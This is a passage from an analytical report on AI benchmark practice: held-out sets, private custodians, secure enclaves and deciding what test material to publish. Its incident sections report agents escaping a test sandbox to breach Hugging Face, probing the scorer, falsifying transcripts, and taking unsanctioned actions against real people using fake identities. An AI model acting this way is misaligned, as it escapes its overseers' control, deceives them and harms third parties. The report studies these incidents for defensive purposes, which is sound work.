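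The reviewing instructions also need regular updates, because models find new ways to cheat. *UserSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents in conversations with simulated users, reports that updating them takes about one person-day for each batch of evaluations.

### Specifications and reference solutions

US CAISI wants benchmark authors to publish a specification that states which tools a model may use, whether it has internet access and which rules belong in the prompt. This takes little effort and would have prevented the mismatch on SWE-bench Verified. It also lets outsiders suggest changes when they find a loophole.

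Deciding whether to publish reference solutions, the worked answers that come with many agent tasks, is harder. These solutions help reviewers a great deal. US CAISI's reviewing models often raised false alarms on hacking tasks because they weren't told how the task's author meant the agent to find the secret string. With the official solutions, they became significantly more reliable. Reference solutions also let other testers confirm that a task is solvable, but published ones can reach models during a test or through training data.

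US CAISI suggests authors could share solutions only on request, or make them hard for automated programs to collect. Sharing on request seems the better default for new tasks, because a leak can't be undone and a short delay would do little harm to the few people who need the solutions. The case is weaker for Cybench, because write-ups of many of its tasks are already online, so withholding the official solutions would mostly inconvenience reviewers.

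Publishing transcripts can also expose answers, because the transcript of a successful run usually contains a working solution. But public transcripts of SWE-bench runs let outsiders check how the leaked code history had affected the leaderboard. US CAISI suggests sharing the data for a representative subset of tasks, which lets outsiders check for problems while the other tasks stay held out.

### Containing a test that someone else wrote

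In July 2026, agents taking a shared test did much more damage than spoiling a score when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that Fortune (2026) describes as freely available. Researchers at UC Berkeley and three other institutions designed it, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The test environment had no direct internet access, OpenAI (2026) reported, but agents could install software through an internal package service. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet.

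OpenAI first described the agents as searching for solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents had read ExploitGym's public paper and code and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

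Faulty tasks contributed to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board came from those 198. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Checking that every task is solvable therefore improves safety as well as the accuracy of scores.

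METR also found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Testers who rely on transcript review should keep a separate record of what the agent did that the agent can't change.

UK AISI also had an incident later that month. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, which a human maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

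UK AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not have to break out. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so better prompts alone would not have prevented the incident.

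Neither organisation had live monitoring designed for these tests. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitoring system, which was not running on these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Anyone can download a public hacking benchmark, including institutions without the security staff to run it safely. Before running one with a capable model, an institution needs to isolate the test machines, watch the agents as they work and have someone on duty who can stop them. It also has to treat any permitted connection, even one used only to install software, as a possible way for an agent to get out of the test environment. Benchmark developers can help by listing the connections each task needs and marking any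 tasks that nobody has solved. An institution that can't contain the test should ask a better-equipped partner to run it.

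## Keeping test data private while letting others verify the results

Keeping questions private avoids many of the problems of published tests, but it stops outsiders from finding errors in the answer key or repeating a result. Testers have tried several compromises, which the table lists from least to most secret.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | How questions can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
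| Public test with a held-out part | Everyone sees the public part; only the author sees the rest | The author sends them to a model on its developer's servers | Writing extra questions |
| Access on request | Approved applicants see the questions | An applicant passes them on or sends them to a hosted model | Vetting applicants |
| Custodian runs submitted models | The custodian holds the questions and often the models | Queries to outside servers; repeated scores that guide tuning | Staff, computing and secure storage |
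| Technical isolation | Neither the model's owner nor the test's owner sees the other's material | Flaws in the hardware, or in code that nobody inspected | Legal agreements and code review |

Testing a model on its developer's servers can leak the test data, a risk that is easy to overlook. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare AI tests with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A student remembers a few questions at most, but the owner of a hosted model receives every question in full and may log it. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, cites a survey's estimate that researchers had leaked more than 4 million pieces of test data to closed models such as ChatGPT.

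The usual safeguard is a contract in which the developer promises not to log the test questions. Google staff defend this practice in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and say that such contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. The contracts are cheap, but testers cannot check that the developer is keeping its promise or that nobody has saved the questions by mistake. Testers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running them on their own machines.

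### How large a held-out set should be

ISED suggests using held-out questions as a control. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it may have trained on the public ones. This works only if the private set is large enough.

Suppose an author draws 500 questions from one pool, publishes 400 and holds back 100. A model scores 82% on the public questions and 74% on the private ones. The standard error of the 8-point gap is:

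√(0.82 × 0.18 / 400 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 100) ≈ 4.8 points

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +17 points. A model that had never seen any of the questions would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. This is enough to suspect that the model had seen some of the questions, but not enough to claim that it had.

With 400 private questions and the same two scores, the standard error falls to 2.9 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

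Publishing more questions would hardly help. With only 100 private questions, the standard error would be 4.4 points even if the public set were unlimited. An author limited to 500 questions in total would do better to split them evenly, which would reduce the error to 3.7 points and make the 8-point gap statistically significant. An author with 400 public questions needs about 430 private ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points.

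The author must also choose the private questions at random. If they happen to be harder, every model will score lower on them than on the public questions. The author can check this by running a few models released before the test came out, which should score about the same on both sets.

A score can be unsound even when there is no gap, because a developer that trains on thousands of imitation questions may raise its scores on both parts equally. ISED therefore believes that only withholding a large proportion of a test can substantially reduce the risk.

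### The hidden half of AILuminate

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, combines several of these arrangements. It tests how chat systems respond to hazardous prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons divided them into a practice test and a hidden official test, each with about 12,000 prompts per language. MLCommons published a tenth of the practice prompts, provides the rest on request, and runs the official test itself.

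Thousands of test prompts requesting dangerous material would normally trigger a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons makes agreements with providers to let its prompts through. No academic benchmark has such agreements, according to MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026). The agreements also allow the provider to identify the test traffic. A provider could in principle save those prompts or answer them more cautiously, and an outsider reading the final grade couldn't rule this out.

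Hidden prompts also become less useful over time. MLCommons plans to retire a prompt when the data show that it no longer distinguishes between models, and to replace it from a reserve. Each change must preserve the balance of topics and difficulty, or this year's grades won't be comparable with last year's. MLCommons therefore needs new prompts, and qualified people to review them, for as long as the benchmark is in use.

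### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 the American agency NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a sequestered testing programme. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), the programme is meant to act as a neutral host for tests, use unreleased data, and measure the state of the art in many fields.

Organisations can take part in two ways, the first of which is as a data provider. A data provider submits an original dataset that others can't access and a meaningful task to perform on it. In return, it learns how leading models perform on that data without having to build a testing operation. A hospital group, for example, might have thousands of scans that it can't publish and no staff who know how to evaluate AI.

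A model provider submits a model, and NIST runs it on the hidden datasets. The provider learns how its model compares with others on the same data and measures. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. NIST protects both the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

The first three tasks require a model to read images and answer in text. NIST has also published results for one system, which it calls "Example Model 1" and describes as an open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three measures.

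| Task | Trials | Measure | Example Model 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons): estimate the probability that a measurement image shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Genomics: judge from an image whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
| Public safety: decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

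These scores, from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, look poor on two of the tasks. The genomics measure weights false alarms and misses equally. If it is a simple average of the two rates, as its name suggests, a coin toss would score 0.5 and beat the model. On quantum dots, a system that always gave each of the three answers a one-third probability would score 0.22 or better, if NIST averages the squared errors over the three answers. The detection cost is harder to interpret because it depends on how heavily NIST weights a missed emergency against a false alarm.

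The example model was still the only entry in mid-August, and no later results appear to be public as of early December. AITE has therefore demonstrated its procedures but has not yet compared any models. NIST currently accepts very few new tests and models, but it hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests automatically. Until then, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

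Even if the questions stay secret, a developer could submit many versions of a model and publish only the luckiest score, as on Chatbot Arena. Under one of the rules described in NIST's *AITE Overview*, the agency posts the results of every submitted system and names the organisation behind it, so readers would see all the scores. A custodian can also limit how often each developer may enter.

NIST has tested face recognition software on sequestered images for about two decades, and often keeps the images secret even after a test ends. The American government and the biometrics industry use the results widely, so companies and officials will evidently accept scores on data they can't see if they trust the institution that holds it.

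### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how that trust can fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced it in November 2024, and OpenAI then reported a record score with its o3 model. Epoch AI disclosed only around the time of that report that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and it did not yet explain what OpenAI could see.

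Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions to all except a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for them, although the contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them this.

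*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a statement from Epoch AI that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

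None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise from the company with the most to gain, while its competitors had no access to the problems. Even a company that never trains on test problems can use them to learn which kinds its models fail on.

The holdout is also small. If a model solves a quarter of the problems, the difference between its score on the 250 problems available to OpenAI and its score on the 50 holdout problems has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points, so only a difference of more than 13 points would be statistically significant. OpenAI was also to receive the statements of the 50 holdout problems, so it could in principle have worked out the solutions itself.

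Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Anyone who publishes a private benchmark should do the same from the start, because readers need to know who paid for the test, who owns it and who can see which parts.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

Contracts and custodians both require trust in people. A secure enclave, a protected environment on a specially designed processor, replaces some of that trust with hardware. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the company operating the machine can't read it.

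Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a pilot in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, ran the evaluation. Singapore's institute ran another with its own prompts. The procedure has five main steps:

1. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
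2. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running. Each party compares this with the software it expects.
3. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it, and the tester uploads its prompts and testing code. Both use encrypted connections.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. A party may black out trade secrets if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
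5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the code, sends the results to whichever party they have agreed on, and shuts down.

The pilot offered weaker protection than this design would. Removing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't have all the code inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild every part of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. An enclave is meant to protect users who don't trust the cloud company, but AVERI still had to trust Google, which also owned the model, on several points.

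An enclave can prove which software ran, but a tester needs other evidence that the uploaded model is the one customers use. The enclave also can't show whether the prompts were any good.

The public can't check the outcome of AVERI's evaluation. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI graded the responses itself and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot was meant to hide the prompts from Google and the model from AVERI, and it did. To give outsiders something to verify, the parties would have to agree in advance to publish the result.

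Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from this protection at under 5%, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, with suitable software and settings, models on newer chips ran almost as fast with the protection as without it.

Human work takes up most of the time this method requires. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried it with Anthropic and the UK institute, using an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that time. When the material is actually secret, lawyers and security staff also have to be involved, and the 2026 team still names legal agreements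 and code review as the main bottleneck.

The 2026 pilot used a single graphics chip and one of Google's smaller models. The largest models need many chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model. Because an enclave is sealed, it also suits question-and-answer tests better than agent tests that need an outside connection. For now, enclaves make most sense for short tests whose prompts are valuable or dangerous enough to justify weeks of negotiation.

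### The case against secrecy

Supporters of private tests argue that a model can't train on a benchmark it has never seen, so "contamination becomes impossible by design", in the words of a session description from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. This holds only while the questions stay off developers' servers, and critics have several other objections.

The most practical drawback of keeping test data private is that outsiders can't find the mistakes in it. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a team that corrected the school maths benchmark GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. The benchmark's faults had hidden this difference, and the team could find them because it could read the questions. The custodian of a private test would have to find such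 faults alone and would have less reason to look for them.

Outsiders also can't judge whether a private test measures what it is meant to measure (its construct validity). A private test of "reasoning" might consist mostly of programming puzzles. A buyer who sees only the name and the score would not know that the score is weak evidence of how well a model does legal work. If several companies run leaderboards based on secret tests and get different results, readers can't work out why.

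Custodians may also have their own interests. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale AI ranks models on private tests while selling services to some of their developers, including OpenAI and Cohere. Companies like this often supply training data too. A custodian could favour its clients deliberately, but Bansal and Maini are more concerned about unintentional bias. If the same experts write a client's training examples and later grade its model, they may prefer answers that resemble their own.

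The researchers simulated this with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of the experts. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' responses to 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy only 39.1% of the time. On the rating scale that Chatbot Arena uses, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points when GPT-4o judged and trailed by 81 when Claude did.

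The experiment shows that the choice of judge can decide a close ranking. It is weaker evidence about real companies, because human experts may behave differently. GPT-4o was also almost neutral between the two copies, so the other copy may have been somewhat better, with each judge favouring its own copy. Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

Governments can keep too much secret as well. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that in August the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models but did not disclose the document or the measures it uses. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it later refused to release key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. Preventing contamination is a good reason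 to hide test questions, but it is a much weaker reason to hide what a test measures.

### Letting outsiders check a private test

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private, including the questions, answer key and scoring thresholds. They recommend publishing its design, which covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board, for example, keeps live SAT questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Few AI benchmarks, public or private, come with such evidence.

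Sample questions help readers see what the hidden questions are like. They are most useful if the author picks them at random from the same pool as the hidden ones. The author can also publish hidden questions once they are no longer in use, which lets outsiders look for errors in past results with little risk to future ones.

An independent auditor can check a random sample of the answer key without exposing the test. If the auditor finds eight wrong answers in 200, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. *TRUCE* calls for auditors who can check private benchmarks, but someone has to pay them. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule that companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditor, according to MINT Research.

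Custodians can also disclose their financial ties. Bansal and Maini propose a "Financial Incentive Statement" listing business ties with the developers being ranked. They also propose strictly separating staff who produce training data from staff who evaluate models. FrontierMath would have caused much less trouble if its first announcement had included such a financial statement.

Secrecy can also be temporary. Cruz and Aji propose an event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers announce the rules and budgets but keep even the types of task secret. They put the questions in an encrypted file and publish its hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. Developers then commit to one version of each model, and the organisers run every model with the same software. Afterwards, the organisers release the questions and the scoring code, so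 anyone can check the answer key and confirm that the questions match the hash.

In this design it matters much less if a hosted model's owner sees the questions during the exam, because the model is already fixed and the organisers won't reuse the questions. The organisers still have to trust the owner not to change the model secretly, and they need a fresh set of good questions for every event. Scores from different years won't be directly comparable unless the organisers keep some questions secret and repeat them. The format suits an occasional public comparison of models, but a government that needs to run the same test on every new release still needs a permanent hidden set of questions and an auditor to check it.

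## Deciding what to publish, what to restrict and what to withhold

Authors usually keep test questions secret to protect the test. Some evaluations also contain material that could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon, and withholding that material protects people. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that researchers who test for dangerous abilities and share their materials could spread those abilities.

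### How evaluation content could do harm

Someone could study published weapons-related questions and answers, or train a model on them. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology, using questions from several public benchmarks as well as its own material (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The copy's scores rose substantially on many biology tests, but most of the gain came from training it to stop refusing and to use a web browser. This is weak evidence that published questions add much danger, and it covers only questions that somebody had judged safe to publish. An answer that amounts to working instructions for a weapon is clearly dangerous to publish, even without experimental evidence.

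People could also reuse test environments to train a model to hack. The same OpenAI team trained another copy on 264 hacking challenges from public competitions. The copy did slightly better on harder challenges it had not seen, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every model failed every task in simulated networks unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and stopping too soon. Agents have become much better at long tasks since 2025, so this reassuring result may be out of date.

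The risk of publishing a task that includes a working attack depends on whether the flaw it exploits has been fixed. If the flaw is still open in real software, anyone who downloads the task can use the attack. If the software's maintainers fixed and described the flaw years ago, the task mostly saves an attacker some time, and only against users who never installed the fix.

The evidence is better for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tried known jailbreak techniques on eight open-weight models, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. A record of which prompts worked would therefore help someone with no expertise. But the techniques were already in circulation, so the study doesn't show how much harm a new publication would add. People who can retrain an open-weight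 model hardly need jailbreaks, since OpenAI's team cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero by retraining it. Jailbreak records probably add the most risk for closed models, whose developers can fix the weakness if they hear about it first.

Elicitation methods help anyone who has access to a suitable model, but some help much more than others. Web browsing helped OpenAI's biology model considerably. For hacking, the team tried several further techniques, such as having the model propose several next steps and choose the best, but none added more than four percentage points. Nobody has measured how much a published elicitation method helps real attackers.

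ISED warns that publishing adversarial results could show people how to cause harm, but it gives no example of someone using a published evaluation this way. The case for withholding therefore rests much more on what people could do with the material than on past incidents.

### Two schemes for deciding

Under ISED's scheme, evaluators publish by default but can withhold hazardous data, attack methods and test sets at risk of contamination. They may still share sensitive details under controls with trusted institutions, such as governments and members of the International Network, and developers may need a full account of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator that withholds a dataset should publicly explain how it built and checked the data, and could add synthetic examples.

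Thurnherr's two tests, on company property and on the damage from a leak, cover only what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the International Network. She would have them share software, standards and definitions of an AI incident by default. She puts detailed methods and forecasts of AI capabilities in a "gray area" that needs case-by-case decisions. An institute would not share reports of security breaches at AI companies or access to unreleased models with the Network, but might share them with one close ally.

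The table applies both schemes to five invented requests.

| Material | ISED | Thurnherr |
|---|---|---|
| Software for running tests | Publish | Share by default |
| A method that brings out a dangerous ability | Keep from the public, but trusted institutions may receive it | Decide case by case |
| 1,000 ordinary maths questions | Hold some back, and preferably a large share | No objection to sharing |
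| A company's results before its model is released | No specific rule | Hold back |
| A hacking task built on an old, patched flaw | Unclear | Unclear |

The schemes agree on the extreme cases. They differ on the maths questions because Thurnherr's criteria leave out contamination, which matters less when material is shared with a few governments than when it is published online. They differ on the company's results because ISED doesn't discuss trade secrets. An institute could combine the two schemes by asking about ownership, misuse and contamination separately for each part of a test.

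The combined scheme would still not settle the hacking task, because neither scheme specifies how much added risk is too much or how to count information that is already public. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) suggests comparing how much each form of release would help attackers and defenders. A written description of an attack mainly helps skilled people on both sides, while an easy-to-use tool also helps attackers who could never have built one. Maple and colleagues also ask how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content has a lawful use. They consider how skilled the likely attackers are, and whether those attackers lack knowledge or physical materials. Publishing a fact matters more if a lack of knowledge is holding attackers back.

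Defaults matter most in unclear cases like this one. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, starts from the opposite default to ISED's. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard. Many of the Forum's experts wanted evaluators to publish their elicitation techniques, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put the techniques in the tier for trusted networks. It suggests that evaluators could still publish general principles and the hours they spent on elicitation.

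The two schemes also give little help when the people involved disagree. A developer may call an embarrassing result hazardous in order to hide it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible contract clause that lets a developer block publication of an outside review's findings, while the public still learns the review's purpose and dates. That is better than complete silence, but it gives the final say to the developer, which has the most to lose. A fairer contract would let the developer ask for time to fix a weakness and would have someone independent settle any dispute about hazards.

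### How earlier benchmarks were released

*Cybench* (2024), a hacking benchmark, published its code and data partly because agents could not yet complete difficult hacking tasks. UK AISI's 2026 estimates show that the best models now can, so that reason no longer applies, but the data is still public.

Later teams relied partly on precedent. *HackWorld* (2025), a test of attacks on websites, justifies its release partly by pointing to similar frameworks that were already public. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of attacks on phone apps, explicitly follows Cybench's decision. Each new release may add little to what is already available, but small additions can add up. Wallace and colleagues warn of the same problem with open-weight models.

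The MobileCybench team found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities while building and running the test, and told the software's maintainers about each one. It released the app environments and the code that checks for successful attacks, but included worked examples for only five of the vulnerabilities, all of them already public. The apps are open-source, so an attacker could still search them for the others.

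Other recent cyber studies have divided their material more finely between what to publish and what to withhold. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can sabotage industrial controllers, plans to release its framework, cleaned-up prompts and the outcome of every attempt, but remove details that would let someone replay a successful attack. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) published a few redacted transcripts and a table of every attempt, but withheld the full logs because they contain collections of attack code. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on unpatched flaws. It published scores for environments with names such as "ENV-A", but withheld the private test inputs and detailed scoring rules.

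Restrictions on use are a weaker safeguard because criminals can ignore them, though they do give honest users clear rules. *CyberDualEval* (2026) measures whether models refuse dangerous hacking requests while still helping with legitimate security work. Its release terms allow only lawful, authorised research, but its developers acknowledge that attackers could use the evaluation to practise jailbreaks.

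In biology, the best-known example of a filtered release is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that cost over $200,000 to develop. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that the question writers avoided the most dangerous knowledge and asked about related topics instead. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped check that publication complied with US export controls. The team kept 122 sensitive biology questions private.

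The non-profit SecureBio has moved towards greater secrecy. Its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks models to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test leaves out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that three further biology tests are not public and that SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading AI companies. SecureBio still publishes models' scores on a public dashboard and runs every model with the same settings.

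Published scores are useful even when the questions are secret, but readers need to know which version of the test produced them. SecureBio originally described VCT as having 322 questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developer, puts the total at 279 and reports results only on the 107 that need no image, so its score is not directly comparable with SecureBio's original results.

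### What secrecy costs and what release risks

Withholding too much can make a safety claim impossible to check. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic expressed its danger thresholds as multiples of a 25% baseline for people using only the internet. A fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, but Anthropic's report did not give the range of possible scores, even though publishing the maximum score would not help anyone build a weapon. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is justified, but conclude that outsiders mostly have to trust the companies' reported results.

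Secrecy can also hold back defensive research, because outside researchers cannot use a secret test. Li and colleagues published WMDP partly so that researchers could develop ways to remove hazardous knowledge from models. Their own method reduced one small model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although it also lost a lot of basic virology knowledge. WMDP was still in use in November 2026, when *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tested another removal method on WMDP's questions and accompanying texts.

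An institute that restricts a dataset this year can still publish it next year, but it cannot take back a release. Maple and colleagues therefore treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. Irreversibility is a good reason to start cautiously when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, but not to withhold a test of ordinary hacking skills indefinitely, because defenders lose something every month they go without it. Anyone who withholds material should set a date for reviewing the decision, because a temporary precaution can easily become permanent.

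Outsiders mainly need a test's method, scoring and uncertainty, while an attacker would want the working details. WMDP offers some evidence that a filtered test can stand in for a more dangerous one. Two models scored about the same on its 122 private questions as on its public biology questions, both before and after the team removed hazardous knowledge from the models. But with so few private questions, chance alone could shift each private score by eight or nine points, and both models were small and dated from 2023.

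Outsiders need answer keys and elicitation methods to check an evaluation, but attackers could also use them. The best available compromise is to have someone independent read them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. A developer may leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in its report. The report should also include at least one sample question and answer, with dangerous words blacked out if necessary.

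This works only if the independent party reviews the material. MLCommons makes its jailbreak prompts and code available to authorised auditors, but at the time of release Maple and colleagues reported only that one member organisation had reviewed the attack code.

Some results are too unreliable to publish, whether or not they are dangerous. MLCommons withheld each model's results for individual hazards because it could not yet give proper margins of error. Child-safety experts had advised that such results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so MLCommons plans to publish them once its measurements are good enough.

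### Three worked cases

The following cases are invented, and the decisions are suggestions that draw on the schemes and examples above.

| Part | Multilingual safety test | Cyber task suite | Virology question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, method, limits and overall scores | Public | Public | Public |
| Scoring | Rubric and judge's prompt public | Code public | Method public; detailed marking notes restricted |
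| Test items | A fifth of the plain requests public | Public once the flaw is patched and disclosed | Approved testers only |
| Solutions or answers | None needed | On request | Approved testers and an auditor |
| Jailbreaks or elicitation | Developers and trusted institutes | Summary public; full scaffold to trusted institutes | Summary public; details to an auditor |
| Transcripts | Developers and trusted institutes | Redacted sample public | Auditor and the model's developer |

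Three government institutes write a multilingual safety test to see whether chat models refuse to help with fraud, threats and invasions of privacy. In each of six languages, the test has 500 plain requests, such as asking for a message to trick a pensioner, and 100 requests with added jailbreak wording.

Readers can't learn anything harmful from the plain requests, so contamination is the only reason to withhold them. The institutes publish a random 100 in each language and keep 400 for testing. They share the jailbreaks only with the affected developers and other members of the International Network. The transcripts go only to the same recipients, because some contain harmful help that a model should have refused.

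Whether to publish the automated judge's prompt is harder to decide. MLCommons withholds its own because a developer could train a model to score well with a known judge. But automated judges have made many mistakes in some languages, and local researchers are well placed to find them. The institutes therefore publish the prompt and have people check a sample of responses in every round, so that a model can't get a good grade just by learning what the judge rewards.

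The three institutes decide together, but each has the final say on its own languages because its staff know the local law. Developers can comment on the report but not block it.

An alarming result would change the plan. If a closed model refuses almost everything in English but helps with most frauds in Swahili, criminals could learn how to get past the safeguards from the headline alone. The institutes would inform the developer and delay publishing that result until the developer fixes the problem or a set period ends. The Frontier Model Forum gives 12 months as an example. That seems too long here, because Swahili speakers are already using the model and ought to know that it is less safe for them. Three months would be more reasonable. A delay would achieve much less for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, since the developer can't fix those copies.

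A university team builds a suite of 40 cyber tasks in which an agent attacks a server. Thirty-four of the tasks use flaws that the software's maintainers have fixed and described publicly. The other six use flaws that the team discovered itself and that have not been fixed.

The team publishes the 34 environments, their scoring code and a list of the network connections each environment needs. It gives reference solutions to researchers who ask and can prove their identity. It describes its scaffold in general terms and states how many hours it spent on tuning. It shares the full scaffold, which doubled the success rate, only with government institutes and established testers. It gives details of the six open flaws only to the maintainers and publishes the scores under neutral labels, as in the study by Heldt and colleagues.

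The team shouldn't make these decisions alone, because it would get more citations from a fully public benchmark. A security specialist from outside the project reviews the release and can stop any part of it. When the maintainers fix and announce one of the six open flaws, the team adds the task based on it to the public set. If they never reply, the task stays private.

Before release, the team could check whether the environments are useful for training attackers by training an open-weight model on 17 of the 34 tasks and comparing its performance on the other 17 before and after. A large improvement would justify limiting the environments to approved users. A small one would be only mildly reassuring, because a success rate of 50% on 17 tasks has a standard error of about 12 percentage points with one attempt at each. The team should also repeat the check when much stronger models appear,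 since it could still restrict the next batch of tasks even though it couldn't recall the published ones.

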